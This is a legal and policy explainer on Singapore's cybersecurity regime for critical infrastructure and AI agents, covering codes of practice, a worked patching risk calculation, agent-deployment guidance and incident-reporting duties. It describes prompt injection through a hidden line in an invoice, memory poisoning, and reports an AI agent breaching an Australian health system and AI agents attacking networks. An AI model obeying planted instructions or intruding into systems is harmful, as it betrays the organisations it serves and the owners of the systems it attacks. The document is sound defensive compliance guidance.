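The Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies, part of Singapore's Ministry of Defence, built a tool for detecting intruders. The tool followed an espionage campaign, which came to light in July 2025, by a group known as UNC3886 against all four of the country's major telecoms companies. Lee reports that the tool is already running on selected critical systems and that the government plans to extend it to all 11 sectors.

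Under the code, as Stephenson Harwood describe it, an owner must help CSA deploy threat detection systems on parts of its network if the Commissioner asks. This duty is narrower than Lee's statement that owners "will need to use" the tool. An owner who has received no request has not breached the code by running only commercial products.

#### The Cyber Trust mark

The Cyber Trust mark is CSA's five-level cybersecurity certification for organisations. CII owners must reach level 5, which covers all 22 of the scheme's domains, or hold an equivalent certificate. The requirement is meant to raise standards in the rest of the organisation, since the Act already regulates the designated systems. The certificate therefore covers how the whole organisation manages cyber risk, including the non-CII systems that support its business. The firm that carries out the owner's statutory audit must be certified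 to the same level.

Most of the new duties do not apply immediately:

| Date | What the owner must have done |
|---|---|
| 29 July 2026 | The new code replaces the old one, and existing duties continue |
| 29 July 2027 | Complied with most of the new duties |
| 31 December 2027 | Obtained the Cyber Trust mark at level 5, or within 24 months of designation for a new owner |
| 29 July 2028 | Completed the first yearly exercise under the new rules, in which staff rehearse their response to a simulated attack |

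The yearly risk assessment has to cover every reasonably identifiable risk to the CII, including an attack that comes through the office network. An owner therefore cannot wait until July 2027 to assess the risk from its interconnected systems, even if the code does not yet require particular controls on them.

### The separate code for cloud services

CSA is also preparing a code for CII that runs on cloud services. The code will bind the CII owner, who will have to work with its cloud provider to put security controls in place. CSA is writing guides with Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure to show how an owner can meet each requirement on their platforms.

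In July, CSA promised to issue the cloud code later in 2026. In early September, CSA's official list, *Codes of Practice*, showed only the July code, but CSA may have issued the cloud code since then. Owners should check the current list, because a code has no effect until the Commissioner publishes a notice of it. Until the notice for the cloud code is published, an owner whose critical system runs in the cloud follows the general code.

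### The alert, the advisory and the Commissioner's letter

CSA responded to Claude Mythos Preview within about a week. It issued an alert on 13 April 2026 and a fuller advisory two days later, addressed to organisations in general, not only CII owners. CSA's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that the newest models can reportedly cut the time to find a flaw and build an exploit "from months to hours".

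The immediate measures CSA recommends are ordinary. The newspaper Dawn reported that CSA urged organisations to patch all critical and high-severity vulnerabilities, use multi-factor authentication on every interface and gateway, and remove access rights that people do not need. *Singapore CSA advisory on risks associated with frontier AI models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, notes that CSA had seen no signs of such misuse as of April. That finding is now out of date, because by late November 2026 Britain's NCSC was reporting a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks.

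The Commissioner's letter in May went specifically to CII owners and was aimed at their boards and senior executives. On 5 May Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, told Parliament about the letter and the cybersecurity reviews that CSA expected from owners. In the letter, the Commissioner asks owners to act but does not direct them to, and in June CSA called its contents "recommendations". The Online Citizen's *CSA orders critical infrastructure owners to review cybersecurity as AI threats escalate* (2026), however, presented the request as an order.

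Under the Act, the Commissioner can formally impose duties on an owner by issuing a code of practice, which requires a published notice, or a written direction under section 12. The letter is neither, so a board commits no offence merely by never discussing the five questions in it.

The letter still has some legal weight because it affects how others will judge the way the owner carried out its binding duties. If an owner's next assessment did not mention AI-enabled attacks, the owner could hardly argue that it was not reasonably practicable to identify a risk that the regulator had described to its board in writing. The Commissioner could reject the assessment and issue a binding direction to do more work.

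The letter could also matter to individual directors, who can be liable under section 36 for the company's offences. It would help a prosecutor show that a director knew about the danger, but the prosecutor would still have to prove that the company had committed an offence. A sensible board would discuss the letter and record its answers in the minutes, with its reasons for rejecting any recommendation.

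### Extra rules for banks

MAS, the financial regulator, has its own binding rules for banks in its Notice on Cyber Hygiene, which covers all their systems, not only CII. A bank must patch each vulnerability as quickly as its risk warrants, and where no patch exists, it must use other controls to reduce the risk.

The notice does not set a number of days either. A bank that could justify taking 30 days when exploits took weeks to appear may be in breach if it still takes 30 days now, even though MAS has not changed the wording. The bank therefore has a second reason to redo its calculations when attackers get faster, and should use the same figures for MAS as for the Commissioner.

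### A worked example: when 30 days is too long

Suppose a hospital owns a patient-records system that is designated as CII. Doctors working from home reach it through an internet-connected remote-access gateway that is not itself designated. In last year's assessment, the hospital allowed 30 days to patch a critical flaw in the gateway. It now repeats the assessment, assuming that attackers have a working exploit 12 hours after a flaw becomes public. The figures are illustrative.

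**Exposure.** The hospital first estimates how many days a year attackers could use a flaw that it has not yet fixed. It expects four critical flaws in the gateway each year and still takes 30 days to patch each one. Last year it assumed that exploits took 25 days to appear, which left the gateway exposed for 5 days per flaw, or 20 days a year. It now assumes that exploits appear after 12 hours, which raises the exposure to 29.5 days per flaw, or 118 days a year. It also allows for one zero-day a year, which last year's assessment ignored, with five days of exposure before it can install a patch. This brings the total to 123 days, about six times last year's estimate.

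**Likelihood.** The hospital puts the chance of a break-in at 0.5% for each exposed day. Multiplying this by the number of exposed days gives 0.1 expected break-ins a year under last year's assumptions and about 0.6 now. The 0.5% is the least certain number, since the hospital has little evidence for it. It may well be too low, because an attacker with AI agents can try many more targets.

**Controls.** An intruder at the gateway still has to reach the records system. Last year the hospital assumed that its firewalls and monitoring would stop 80% of intruders, largely because people take days to explore a network and the security team would notice them. An AI agent could explore the network in less than a day, as GPT-6.2 Astra usually did on AISI's defended test network, though nobody there was responding to alarms. The hospital therefore lowers its estimate to 50%.

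**Remaining risk.** The hospital now expects an intruder to reach patient records about once every 3 years, instead of once every 50. It estimates that such an attack would put the records out of use for three days and force the hospital to send ambulances elsewhere. The board's resilience framework allows an interruption that long at most once every 25 years, so the hospital has to act.

The owner decides to buy a second gateway, so that staff can patch one while doctors use the other, and sets a three-day limit for patching critical flaws. Together, these measures reduce the remaining risk to about once in 27 years, just within what the board accepts.

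| | Last year | Rerun, same defences | Rerun, second gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to patch | 30 days | 30 days | 3 days |
| Time until attackers have an exploit | 25 days | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| Exposed days a year from four known flaws | 20 | 118 | 10 |
| Exposed days a year from one zero-day | Not counted | 5 | 5 |
| Expected break-ins a year at the gateway | 0.100 | 0.615 | 0.075 |
| Share of intruders that other controls stop | 80% | 50% | 50% |
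| Intruder reaches patient records | Once in 50 years | Once in 3 years | Once in 27 years |

Faster patching does not reduce the risk from the zero-day, which now accounts for a third of the exposure. The hospital could disconnect the gateway whenever it learns of a flaw that has no patch. Doctors could not work from home while it is disconnected, so the hospital should decide in advance who can order a disconnection at night.

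**Written acceptance.** Someone then has to accept the remaining risk. The regulations require the report to state what the owner will do about each risk, and the code requires the owner to set out in writing who has authority over trade-offs between cyber risk and other aims. A useful acceptance would name that person, describe the remaining risk and the assumptions behind it, and expire on a fixed date. It would also list events that reopen the decision early, such as a critical flaw that stays unpatched for more than three days. The Commissioner can find the assessment unsatisfactory even if the risk has been accepted.

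The hospital's security practices are no worse than last year, but it has to pay for a second gateway because attackers have better tools. The Act does not require the developers of those tools to share the cost or to warn the hospital before they release a stronger model.

### How the exercise goes wrong

The easiest mistake is to use a certificate as evidence that a control works. The hospital's new Cyber Trust mark, for example, is evidence that the hospital has suitable policies and practices across the 22 domains. It does not support the 50% figure, because it does not measure how often an intruder who has taken over the gateway would reach the records system.

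A penetration test can measure what share of intruders the controls stop. The hospital could give testers control of the gateway and let them try to reach a copy of the records system, using AI agents as a real attacker would. Ten attempts would be a small sample, but better evidence than a certificate. If eight succeeded, the controls would be stopping 20% of intruders rather than 50%, and the remaining risk would rise to once in 17 years, which is more often than the board accepts.

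Regulation Tomorrow's *ASIC urges immediate cyber resilience measures amid rising AI driven threats* (2026) reports that Australia's corporate regulator, ASIC, has similarly told the financial firms it supervises that boards should have evidence such as test results, audit findings and independent validation, and not rely only on assurances. CSA seems to be taking a similar approach, as it plans to add technical guidance on penetration testing and simulated attacks to its code.

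Another mistake is to start counting the hospital's three days too late. They should run from the moment a flaw becomes public. Suppose they run from when the IT department opens a repair ticket, and that usually happens four days later. The hospital's reports would show that it met its target every time, but the gateway would be exposed for 31 days a year and the remaining risk would be about once in 13 years.

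The precise-looking result can also mislead the board. If the chance of a break-in on an exposed day is 1% rather than 0.5%, the remaining risk doubles, again to about once in 13 years. Nobody at the hospital can say which figure is right. The report should show the board both results, because a defence that is acceptable only at the lower figure leaves no margin for error.

### What an auditor would look for

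An auditor could not fail the hospital simply for taking 30 days to patch the gateway, since the code sets no limit in days. But the auditor also has to judge whether the controls suit the threats the hospital faces, and a schedule that relies on exploits taking 25 days to appear no longer does. To check the new assessment, a careful auditor would ask for:

- the dates on which the last few critical flaws became public and the times at which staff installed each patch, including the slowest case and not just the average
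- the source of each figure in the calculation, and the result if the least certain ones are wrong
- the full report of the latest penetration test, with proof that the hospital fixed what the testers found
- a record of staff disconnecting the gateway in an exercise, preferably at night or on a public holiday
- board minutes that show directors saw the remaining risk before anyone accepted it
- the signed acceptance, its expiry date, and evidence that someone reopened it when one of the listed events occurred

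If the hospital could produce only the certificate and a written patching policy, the auditor would know what the hospital intended to do but not whether its defences worked. The auditor should record this lack of evidence as a finding, and the Commissioner would receive it with the rest of the report within 30 days of the audit's completion.

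## Putting AI agents to work under Singapore's guidance

No Singapore statute deals specifically with AI agents. CSA, IMDA and MAS have issued detailed guidance on deploying them, but most of it is voluntary, and ignoring it is not an offence. However, older laws require "reasonable" security without defining it for AI, and a regulator may use the guidance to decide what was reasonable after an incident.

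In October 2024, CSA published its *Guidelines on Securing AI Systems* (2024) for organisations that own AI systems, along with a companion guide of practical measures. A year later it consulted on an addendum about agents, *Securing Agentic AI* (2026). The addendum's page is now dated 17 June 2026 but is still labelled "for public consultation". IMDA launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026 to address risks such as unauthorised payments and theft of personal data, according to The Star's *Singapore launches framework to safeguard against rogue AI agents* (2026).

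CSA's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (May 2026) contains the most concrete steps. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people install on their own computers. CSA took the steps from an IMDA case study, and IMDA considers many of the underlying principles broadly applicable to other agents. Suppose a furniture importer wants an agent to read suppliers' emailed invoices, match them to orders and pay them.

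### Limit what the agent can reach

CSA advises organisations to use several narrow agents instead of one with broad access, so that an intruder who takes over one of them gains little. The importer could have one agent that reads invoices but cannot pay them, and another that prepares payments but has no access to email.

The division is useful because an agent can mistake text it reads for instructions. A fraudster could hide a line in an invoice telling the agent to pay a new bank account. If the first agent can pass on only a supplier number, an order number and an amount, the second will take the bank details from the importer's own records, so the hidden line will not change them. The fraudster could still inflate the amount, so the second agent's software should also compare the amount with the order.

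Each agent should have its own login details rather than an employee's. CSA recommends keeping these details in a secure vault and giving the agent short-lived tokens, which limits how long a stolen token can be used. It also recommends sending the agent's outgoing traffic through a proxy, an intermediate server that can block and record connections.

### Decide which actions need a person's approval

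CSA's examples of actions that need human approval are financial transactions, running code in a live system, deleting critical data and sending external communications. It advises organisations to enforce approval through the system itself, not only through the agent's instructions. A model may fail to follow an instruction, or an attacker may manipulate it into ignoring one, but a payment system that requires a manager's login will still block the payment.

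Approval can become a formality. If the agent prepares 200 payments a day and the manager spends ten seconds on each, the review takes about half an hour and catches very little. IMDA's framework, in the copy on compliancehub.wiki (2026), therefore recommends regular audits of whether human oversight still works.

The importer might let the agent pay known suppliers up to S$500 without approval, so that the manager has time to examine larger payments. The importer would also need a daily limit, because a compromised agent could otherwise make hundreds of payments of S$499. The IMDA case study recommends that accepting the risks of a more powerful agent be "an intentional decision", so someone should approve these limits in writing.

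Financial firms are trying to automate part of this check. In July, MAS and industry partners published a white paper, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime*. It proposes checkpoints that verify and record each action before an agent takes it, so that the agent stays within a set mandate and risk limits (Xinhua, *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance*, 2026). MAS's reason was that agents increasingly act faster than people can practically supervise.

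### Check the tools and suppliers

An agent depends on software from several sources: the model, the program that runs it, and add-ons that give it new abilities, which OpenClaw calls skills. A malicious skill can misuse any access the agent has. CSA tells individuals to install skills only from trusted sources whose origin they can verify, and companies have at least as much reason to do so.

CSA also advises organisations not to use the open-source form of OpenClaw in mission-critical environments or on systems that handle sensitive data. The importer handles invoices that contain bank details, so it should probably look for another product. CSA mentions two variants, NanoClaw and Nvidia's NemoClaw, but it does not endorse any alternative and leaves organisations to verify whether these two are secure enough.

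The importer should ask the supplier which developer's model the product uses, who keeps the data, and how soon the supplier would warn of a flaw. The importer has no right to an answer under the guidance, so it should put these points in the contract before signing.

### Test the agent and keep its logs

IMDA's framework recommends testing the agent before deployment to check that it completes its tasks accurately, follows policy and uses its tools properly. CSA adds "negative tests", in which staff try to make a safeguard fail. The importer could send the agent a duplicate invoice, an invoice from an unknown supplier and one with a hidden instruction, and check that each reaches a manager.

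Passing a test once means little, because a model may respond differently to the same input. Even if the agent handles the malicious invoice correctly in 20 independent runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that upper limit to 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure. These figures apply only to that invoice, not to the others a fraudster will try.

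CSA wants organisations to log every action and the agent that took it. OpenClaw writes its logs to a temporary folder by default, which a computer may clear when it restarts, so CSA advises redirecting them to permanent storage. Without the logs, the importer could not easily tell how many false invoices an agent had paid.

### Shut it down and rebuild it

To stop an agent quickly, the importer should be able to revoke its login details as well as close the program, since another copy may still be running. Staff should rehearse this, and the company should know how it will pay suppliers while the agent is stopped.

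CSA advises rebuilding a compromised agent from a copy known to be clean, and extending the recovery to its stored memory and connected services where relevant. Restarting the agent is not enough, because agents can keep notes from one task to the next. An attacker who plants an instruction in those notes, a technique known as memory poisoning, may regain control as soon as the agent reads it.

### The Bee Cheng Hiang case

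Singapore's first reported AI-related data breach came from faulty AI-generated code, not from an attacker or an autonomous agent. In April 2026 an employee of Bee Cheng Hiang, a company known for its barbecued meat, asked a generative AI tool to write a program for sending a mass email in batches, but did not ask it to hide the recipients from one another. The code differed from a correct version only in the position of a couple of brackets. As Chee reported in *Bee Cheng Hiang customers’ e-mail addresses exposed* (2026), the program sent marketing emails to 1,000 customers at a time with every address visible, exposing more than 95,000 addresses.

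The employee had tested the program only by reading its activity logs, which would have shown that it was sending emails, and had not looked at the test email itself. Nobody else checked the work, and the company had no policy on using generative AI.

The breach fell under the Personal Data Protection Act 2012 (PDPA), which requires organisations to make reasonable security arrangements for the personal data they hold. The Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), which enforces the Act, attributed the breach to human error, not to a malfunction of the AI tool. The Cybersecurity Act had little relevance because there had been no intrusion.

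On 2 September the PDPC accepted a voluntary undertaking, a formal promise to improve, from Bee Cheng Hiang instead of fining it. Among other things, the company will have someone independent review AI-generated code that involves personal data, send test emails to dummy accounts first, and install a technical block on mass emails that show multiple addresses. The block is probably the most reliable measure, because it works even when a reviewer misses the mistake.

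CSA's advice on human approval for external communications would have helped only if the approver had opened the email. A manager who read the same logs as the employee would have approved it too.

### How voluntary guidance gains force

#### The duty to protect personal data

The PDPA's security duty does not mention AI, but "reasonable" security depends on what a careful organisation would do, and published guidance is good evidence of that. After the Bee Cheng Hiang case, the PDPC said organisations should assess how AI tools would affect personal data before using them in their operations, and should have policies, tests and reviews for those tools. A company that does none of this and leaks data through an agent will struggle to show that its security was reasonable.

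The PDPC had already rejected one likely defence, finding in *Voluntary Undertaking by Asia Properties & Assets Consultancy Pte Ltd* that organisations cannot rely merely on the diligence of individual employees. The company had trained its staff but had no process for checking addresses before emails went out, and one was sent in error.

The maximum fine is S$1 million or 10% of annual turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher, but actual fines have been far smaller. The PDPC fined a travel agency S$47,000 after an intruder took the data of 336,759 people (Baker McKenzie, 2026). In November 2026 it fined the law firm Rajah & Tann S$247,000 over a theft of data, including bank account and insurance details, that affected more than 100,000 people. The firm's cybersecurity staff had dismissed warnings, according to The Star's *Top Singapore law firm fined S$247,000 for data breach* (2026).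 Neither case was about AI, but both show that the PDPC fines organisations for poor security.

The PDPA would not apply if the importer's agent damaged another company's server without exposing personal data. The other company might sue, but probably no regulator would ask whether the importer had followed CSA's advice unless one of the two companies was in a regulated sector.

#### Certification and contracts

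CSA added AI security to both of its certification schemes for organisations in April 2025. Cyber Essentials is a set of basic measures suited to smaller organisations, while the Cyber Trust mark starts from an assessment of the organisation's own risks. Both are voluntary for most organisations, but owners of designated systems need level 5 of the Cyber Trust mark or an equivalent, so their required certification covers the security of the AI they use. Neither scheme certifies that a particular agent or model is safe.

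A customer can also make guidance binding by contract. If a hospital's tender requires suppliers to follow CSA's addendum on agents, a supplier that gives its agent an administrator's login has broken its contract, though not any statute. The hospital would have to specify which recommendations apply, because much of the guidance is too general for a court to enforce.

#### Financial firms

MAS issued its guidelines on AI risk management on 7 October 2026, eleven months after proposing them. They apply to all financial institutions and all kinds of AI, and firms can scale their measures to the risk, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). Breaking an MAS guideline is not in itself an offence, but MAS considers compliance when judging how well a firm manages risk. A bank therefore has more reason to follow MAS's guidelines than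 the importer does to follow CSA's.

A financial institution remains accountable for AI that others develop, operate or provide, as CNA reports in *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). A bank that buys a customer-service agent would have to answer to MAS for what the agent does, even if the bank cannot inspect the model.

Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, lists 7 October 2027 as the effective date for the guidelines' parts on oversight and risk-management systems, and 7 October 2028 for the parts on AI life cycle controls and the firm's own capabilities. MAS also plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance on agents would be useful, according to Benicia Tan's *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026).

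MAS is more cautious about agents that customers use with their banks. Its chief, Chia Der Jiun, warned consumers in November not to give agents their login details because safeguards were still too weak, as Goh reported in *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details* (2026). MAS intends to develop a common "know your agent" protocol that would let banks check an agent's identity and authority.

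| Document | For whom | Does it bind? | What can give it force |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSA's guidelines and companion guide, 2024 | Owners of AI systems | No | PDPA, contracts |
| CSA's addendum on agents, 2026 | Owners of AI agents | No | PDPA, contracts |
| IMDA's framework for agentic AI, 2026 | Organisations that deploy agents | No | PDPA, contracts |
| CSA's OpenClaw advisory, 2026 | Individuals and organisations | No | PDPA, contracts |
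| Cyber Essentials and Cyber Trust marks, with AI since 2025 | Organisations that seek certification | Only where a law or contract requires the mark | The code of practice for CII owners (Cyber Trust level 5) |
| MAS's AI guidelines, 2026 | All financial institutions | Not as law | Supervision by MAS, from October 2027 |

### What the guidance expects of developers

These documents set few expectations for model developers. CSA wrote its guidelines for system owners, including developers that run their own models, so these developers should protect their models from theft and tampering. But the guidelines cover attacks on AI systems, and the danger from a frontier model is largely that it can attack other people's systems.

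The tests in IMDA's framework have the same limit. They check whether an agent does its job and keeps to its rules, so a model could pass and still be able to take over a company network if someone told it to. None of the steps described here calls for developers to measure that ability before release or to report the result to Singapore.

The PDPC comes closest to addressing developers directly. Its June 2026 proposal on generative AI, as DSCI summarises it, divides data protection responsibilities among model providers, those who build systems on the models and those who deploy the systems. The PDPC published its guidance the following month. The guidance covers personal data, such as whether a company may train a model on its customers' records, and does not address hacking ability.

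This kind of testing depends on cooperation, which the guidance does not require of developers. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, wrote in October that Singapore must work with developers, outside testers and other countries' AI safety organisations to understand what advanced models can do. Chee's *Use AI to fight AI threats as part of Singapore's multi-layered approach* (2026) also reports that Singapore had just joined the EU and 19 other countries in calling for stronger safeguards on frontier models.

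### Why the government prefers guidance

The government argues that much of the necessary law already exists. Tan Kiat How, the senior minister of state, told Parliament in October that the risks of agents were "extensions of existing challenges", according to AsiaOne's *'Cannot wait for others to tell us'* (2026). He said the government was reviewing how to strengthen existing frameworks. He also said sector regulators already work with operators of critical services on safeguards, as Elysia Tan reported in *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; safeguards under review* (2026).

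Guidance is also easier to change than legislation. CSA responded to OpenClaw by name within months of its appearance, and in November it issued another advisory, with IMDA and the Government Technology Agency, on personal AI agents. An Act that prescribed controls for the agents of early 2026 might already need amending. The government applied similar reasoning when an MP, Tin Pei Ling, proposed a national registry where anyone could verify an agent's identity and mandate. AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026) reports that the government supported the aim but preferred to build on emerging industry standards and decide later whether a registry was necessary.

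Teo argues that developers' safeguards matter but cannot be enough, because criminals can use open-weight models instead. Singapore therefore has "no better alternative" to stronger defences.

The weakness of relying on guidance is that organisations may not follow it. When Bee Cheng Hiang was breached, CSA's guidelines had been available for 18 months and IMDA's framework for three months, yet the company had no AI policy. We can't infer much about other companies from one case, but a small firm using AI for the first time needs advice and may not know it exists.

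A statute could still allow flexibility. Parliament could impose a short general duty to keep agents under control and leave the details to a code that CSA can revise, as the Cybersecurity Act already does for critical systems. Such a duty would cover the importer whose agent damages someone else's server. It would also burden many small firms whose agents only do low-risk work such as sorting invoices, so Parliament would need to limit it to agents that can do serious harm.

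Teo also told Parliament that no government agency had received a report of an attack by an unsupervised AI agent. This is weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because breaches can go unreported for months. An OpenAI agent entered an Australian government health system in June, but OpenAI discovered the breach only in August and alerted the authorities weeks later. Another MP, Alex Yam, asked whether developers had to notify the Singapore authorities promptly of such breaches. Tan replied that Singapore "certainly welcomes" companies taking responsibility, and that it could not just wait for others to report that they were hacking it. He did not identify any duty on developers to notify the authorities.

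Rules for developers would not stop a determined criminal who uses an open-weight model, but that does not answer Yam's question. The Australian breach involved a developer's own agent, which the developer was able to monitor, stop and report.

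## Reporting a cyber incident in Singapore

An owner of critical information infrastructure must telephone the Cyber Security Agency within two hours of learning that an intruder, whether a person or an AI agent, has entered a designated system. A bank may also have to notify the Monetary Authority of Singapore and the Personal Data Protection Commission of the same incident, each by a separate deadline. These duties all fall on the organisation that suffered the intrusion. If an AI model carried out the intrusion, its developer has no equivalent duty, though the Commissioner of Cybersecurity can question the developer once someone else has reported the incident.

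### Which incidents a CII owner must report

Section 14 of the Cybersecurity Act requires owners to report "prescribed" incidents. The regulations prescribe four kinds:

- hacking a system to gain unauthorised access or control
- installing or running malicious software on it
- intercepting communications between the system and an authorised user
- a denial-of-service attack (flooding a system with traffic so that it stops working), or any other unauthorised act that affects its availability

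Even harmless intrusions must be reported, such as when an AI agent enters a designated system, reads one record and leaves. It is less clear whether failed attempts must be reported, because hacking "to gain" access could include them. An owner that faces thousands of automated attempts a day cannot practically report each one by telephone, so it should ask the CSA officer named in its designation notice which ones to report.

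Until October 2025 the duty covered only the designated system and the connected systems under the owner's control. The 2024 amendment added suppliers' connected systems and everything else the owner controls. The Government Gazette's *Cybersecurity (Critical Information Infrastructure) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025) set the current deadlines:

| Where the incident happens | First report to CSA |
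|---|---|
| The designated system | Within 2 hours |
| A connected system that the owner controls | Within 2 hours |
| A connected system that a supplier controls | Within 2 hours |
| Any other system the owner controls, if the incident disrupts or degrades the essential service | Within 2 hours |
| Any other system the owner controls, if it does not | In a quarterly report, and also within 2 hours in four circumstances |

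The four circumstances are that the owner:

- learns that members of the public can observe an effect of the incident
- learns that the attacker exploited a zero-day
- learns that the incident involved a technical trace that the Commissioner had already warned it about in writing as a sign of an advanced persistent threat
- suspects that an advanced persistent threat caused the incident

An attack by an AI agent that finds its own way in will often meet the zero-day test, which applies if the flaw was missing from four public databases when the attacker used it. The tests for advanced persistent threats fit patient human spies better. They require an "adversary" that uses advanced techniques and persists, for example by staying hidden for a long time. The fast-moving agents in the August print-server campaign used published flaws, so they would probably meet neither test. A CII owner hit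 in the same way on an isolated office system could wait and include the incident in its quarterly report, unless the public noticed.

#### Suppliers and systems that belong to someone else

The owner must report a break-in at a connected supplier, but the Act does not require the supplier to tell the owner. The owner therefore needs a contract that requires the supplier to do so within a short deadline. If the contract allows 24 hours, the owner can comply with the Act and CSA may still learn of the break-in a day late.

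For third-party-owned CII, section 16I requires the essential-service provider to obtain a commitment from the system's owner that includes such a term. The provider itself must then notify the Commissioner. Jacob, Poon and Choo (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, advise organisations to prepare these agreements in advance. The Act leaves both deadlines to regulations, and the 2025 regulations quoted above cover only provider-owned CII, so a provider should not assume that it has two hours.

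Owners of systems of temporary concern have a similar duty under section 17F. The duty covers the designated system and systems connected to it, including a supplier's, but not the owner's unconnected systems.

### When the two hours begin

Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026 Comparisons* (2026), a guide written by the law firm Drew & Napier, says the two-hour reporting deadline runs from when the incident occurs. Under the regulations, it runs from when the owner becomes aware of the incident, which can be weeks later if an intruder goes undetected.

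Neither the Act nor the regulations define "aware", but section 36 lets a court treat what employees knew while doing their jobs as evidence of what the company knew. If an analyst on the night shift recognises an intrusion at 03:00, the reporting period has probably begun, even if the head of security first hears of it at 09:00.

The law is less clear if software detects the intrusion first. Suppose a bank's AI monitoring tool detects it at 03:00 and nobody reads the alert until 09:00. Section 36 also mentions a company's "agent", but that word normally means a person who acts for the company, not a program. The bank could argue that it became aware at 09:00. The Commissioner might reply that the bank had designed its monitoring badly, since section 14 also requires owners to establish the detection processes that the code of practice sets out. It would be safer for the bank to have the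 tool alert someone immediately, even at night.

### What each report contains

The owner makes the first report by telephone. It can send a text message or an online form instead only if it cannot get through within a reasonable time. Under the 2018 regulations in the Government Gazette, as amended, the caller has to give:

- the CII that the incident relates to, and the owner's name and contact number
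- the nature of the incident, which system it affected, and when and how it occurred
- the effects observed so far
- the caller's own name, position, organisation and contact number

The owner must explain the cause of the incident in the second report, which is written and due within 72 hours of the owner becoming aware of the incident. The report also covers the impact on systems and on the business, and what the owner has done in response. The owner has to provide these details "to the fullest extent practicable", so it can say that it does not yet know something.

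A final report is due within 30 days after the owner submits the second report, counting Sundays and public holidays, so submitting the second report early also brings the final deadline forward. Before the 2025 changes, owners had 14 days to submit the second report and did not have to send a final one. An owner that took the full 14 days under an incident plan based on the 2018 text would now miss the second deadline by 11 days.

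The Commissioner can extend a deadline for good reasons if the owner applies in writing (section 41A). This could help with a final report that depends on a slow investigation. It is not much use for the first report, because phoning that in should take no longer than writing the application.

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) wants early reports so that it knows what is happening across the country and can coordinate a national response, according to its *Provisions in the Cybersecurity (Amendment) Act to Come Into Force* (2025). Early reporting matters more when one attacker can use hundreds of AI agents against many organisations at once, because the first victim's report may be the only warning the others get.

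An owner that fails to report without a reasonable excuse commits an offence punishable by the fine of up to S$100,000 described earlier. Parliament of Singapore's *Cybersecurity (Amendment) Bill* (2024) provided for a civil penalty as an alternative to prosecution, of up to S$500,000 or 10% of annual turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher. This provision was not among those that took effect in October 2025.

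### Reports to other authorities

#### The PDPC

Under the PDPA, an organisation that has reason to believe someone has accessed its personal data without authority must assess the breach "in a reasonable and expeditious manner". If the breach affects at least 500 people or is likely to cause significant harm to anyone, the organisation must notify the PDPC within three calendar days of concluding that the breach is notifiable.

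The organisation must also tell the people affected if significant harm is likely. The law presumes such harm for certain combinations of data, such as an account name and its password. The organisation does not have to tell them if its quick action, or a technical measure already protecting the data, such as strong encryption, makes the harm unlikely.

Under the PDPA, a company that processes data on behalf of another organisation is a data intermediary and must tell that organisation of a breach without undue delay. A developer whose model handles a bank's customer records under contract could have this duty.

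#### MAS and other sector regulators

MAS's technology-risk notices require financial institutions to notify it of system malfunctions and IT security incidents, and to send it an analysis of the root cause and impact within 14 days. The notice for banks has long required them to notify MAS within one hour of discovering an incident that severely disrupts operations or materially affects service to customers. Banks should check the current notice, but should plan to notify MAS before CSA.

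Hospitals and other health-care providers may also have to report to the Ministry of Health. The Chambers guide describes a Health Information Bill that would require them to report a confirmed incident within two hours and send details within 14 days. Parliament was still debating the Bill when the guide was written, so providers should check whether these duties have started.

#### IMDA

Licensees under the Digital Infrastructure Act will have to report certain incidents and service disruptions to IMDA. The minister will set the start date under the Parliament of Singapore's *Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026). IMDA will pass relevant reports to CSA. Lee adds that the government may later also require operators to tell their users about disruptions.

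The pending Part 3D of the Cybersecurity Act would require major cloud and data centre companies to report incidents that disrupt their service in Singapore or significantly affect their business there. This duty would not clearly apply when a customer rents a server that keeps working normally and uses it to run an AI agent that carries out attacks.

### What the Commissioner can demand

Once the Commissioner has information about an incident, section 19 lets officers question anyone and demand records, even from a company that owns no CII. The Act does not require this information to come from the victim. If someone ignores a notice to attend an interview, a magistrate can order them to attend.

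People can withhold legally privileged information, but they cannot refuse to provide information because a contract requires them to keep it confidential. If a cloud company is asked for a customer's logs, it therefore has to provide them. Section 19 protects the company from a claim for breach of contract if it acts in good faith and with reasonable care.

Section 20 adds stronger powers for serious incidents. An incident qualifies if it creates a risk of significant harm to CII or of disruption to an essential service, or if it threatens a national interest such as public health. It can also qualify based on how badly it could harm people in Singapore, how many computers it puts at risk or how valuable the information on them is. A mass theft of records from an online shop could meet that last test.

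For a serious incident, officers can require a computer's owner to scan it for weaknesses, let them install monitoring software, or stop using it so as to preserve evidence. They can enter premises after giving reasonable notice. They can also take a computer without the owner's consent if the investigation needs it, no less disruptive method would work, and the benefit outweighs the harm to the owner.

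Officers must keep what they learn secret, and a company can mark information as confidential if it gives written reasons. The Commissioner may still pass evidence of computer crime to the police (section 43).

### What the powers achieve against a foreign developer

Suppose the logs show that an attacking agent used a model on servers in California. The model's developer may know whose account the agent used, what instructions it received and which other organisations it broke into. The Commissioner would want this information, but the developer has no office, staff or assets in Singapore.

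Section 19 may not apply to the developer at all, because a statute is usually presumed not to apply abroad. The Commissioner could counter that section 38, on investigating offences, lets officers summon only people "within the limits of Singapore", while section 19 has no such restriction. The Commissioner also has a duty to respond to incidents that threaten Singapore wherever they occur (section 5).

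Delivering the notice is also awkward. Section 42 allows officers to serve a company at its registered or principal office in Singapore, but this developer has no such office. They can use email only if the company has given them an address for that purpose. They could hand the notice to the company secretary in person, but they would have to send someone to California to do it.

If the developer then ignored the notice, Singapore would have no practical way to collect even the small fines the Act allows. Rahmat Lim & Partners similarly note that the Commissioner's power to designate computers located abroad does not let the Commissioner take enforcement action outside Singapore.

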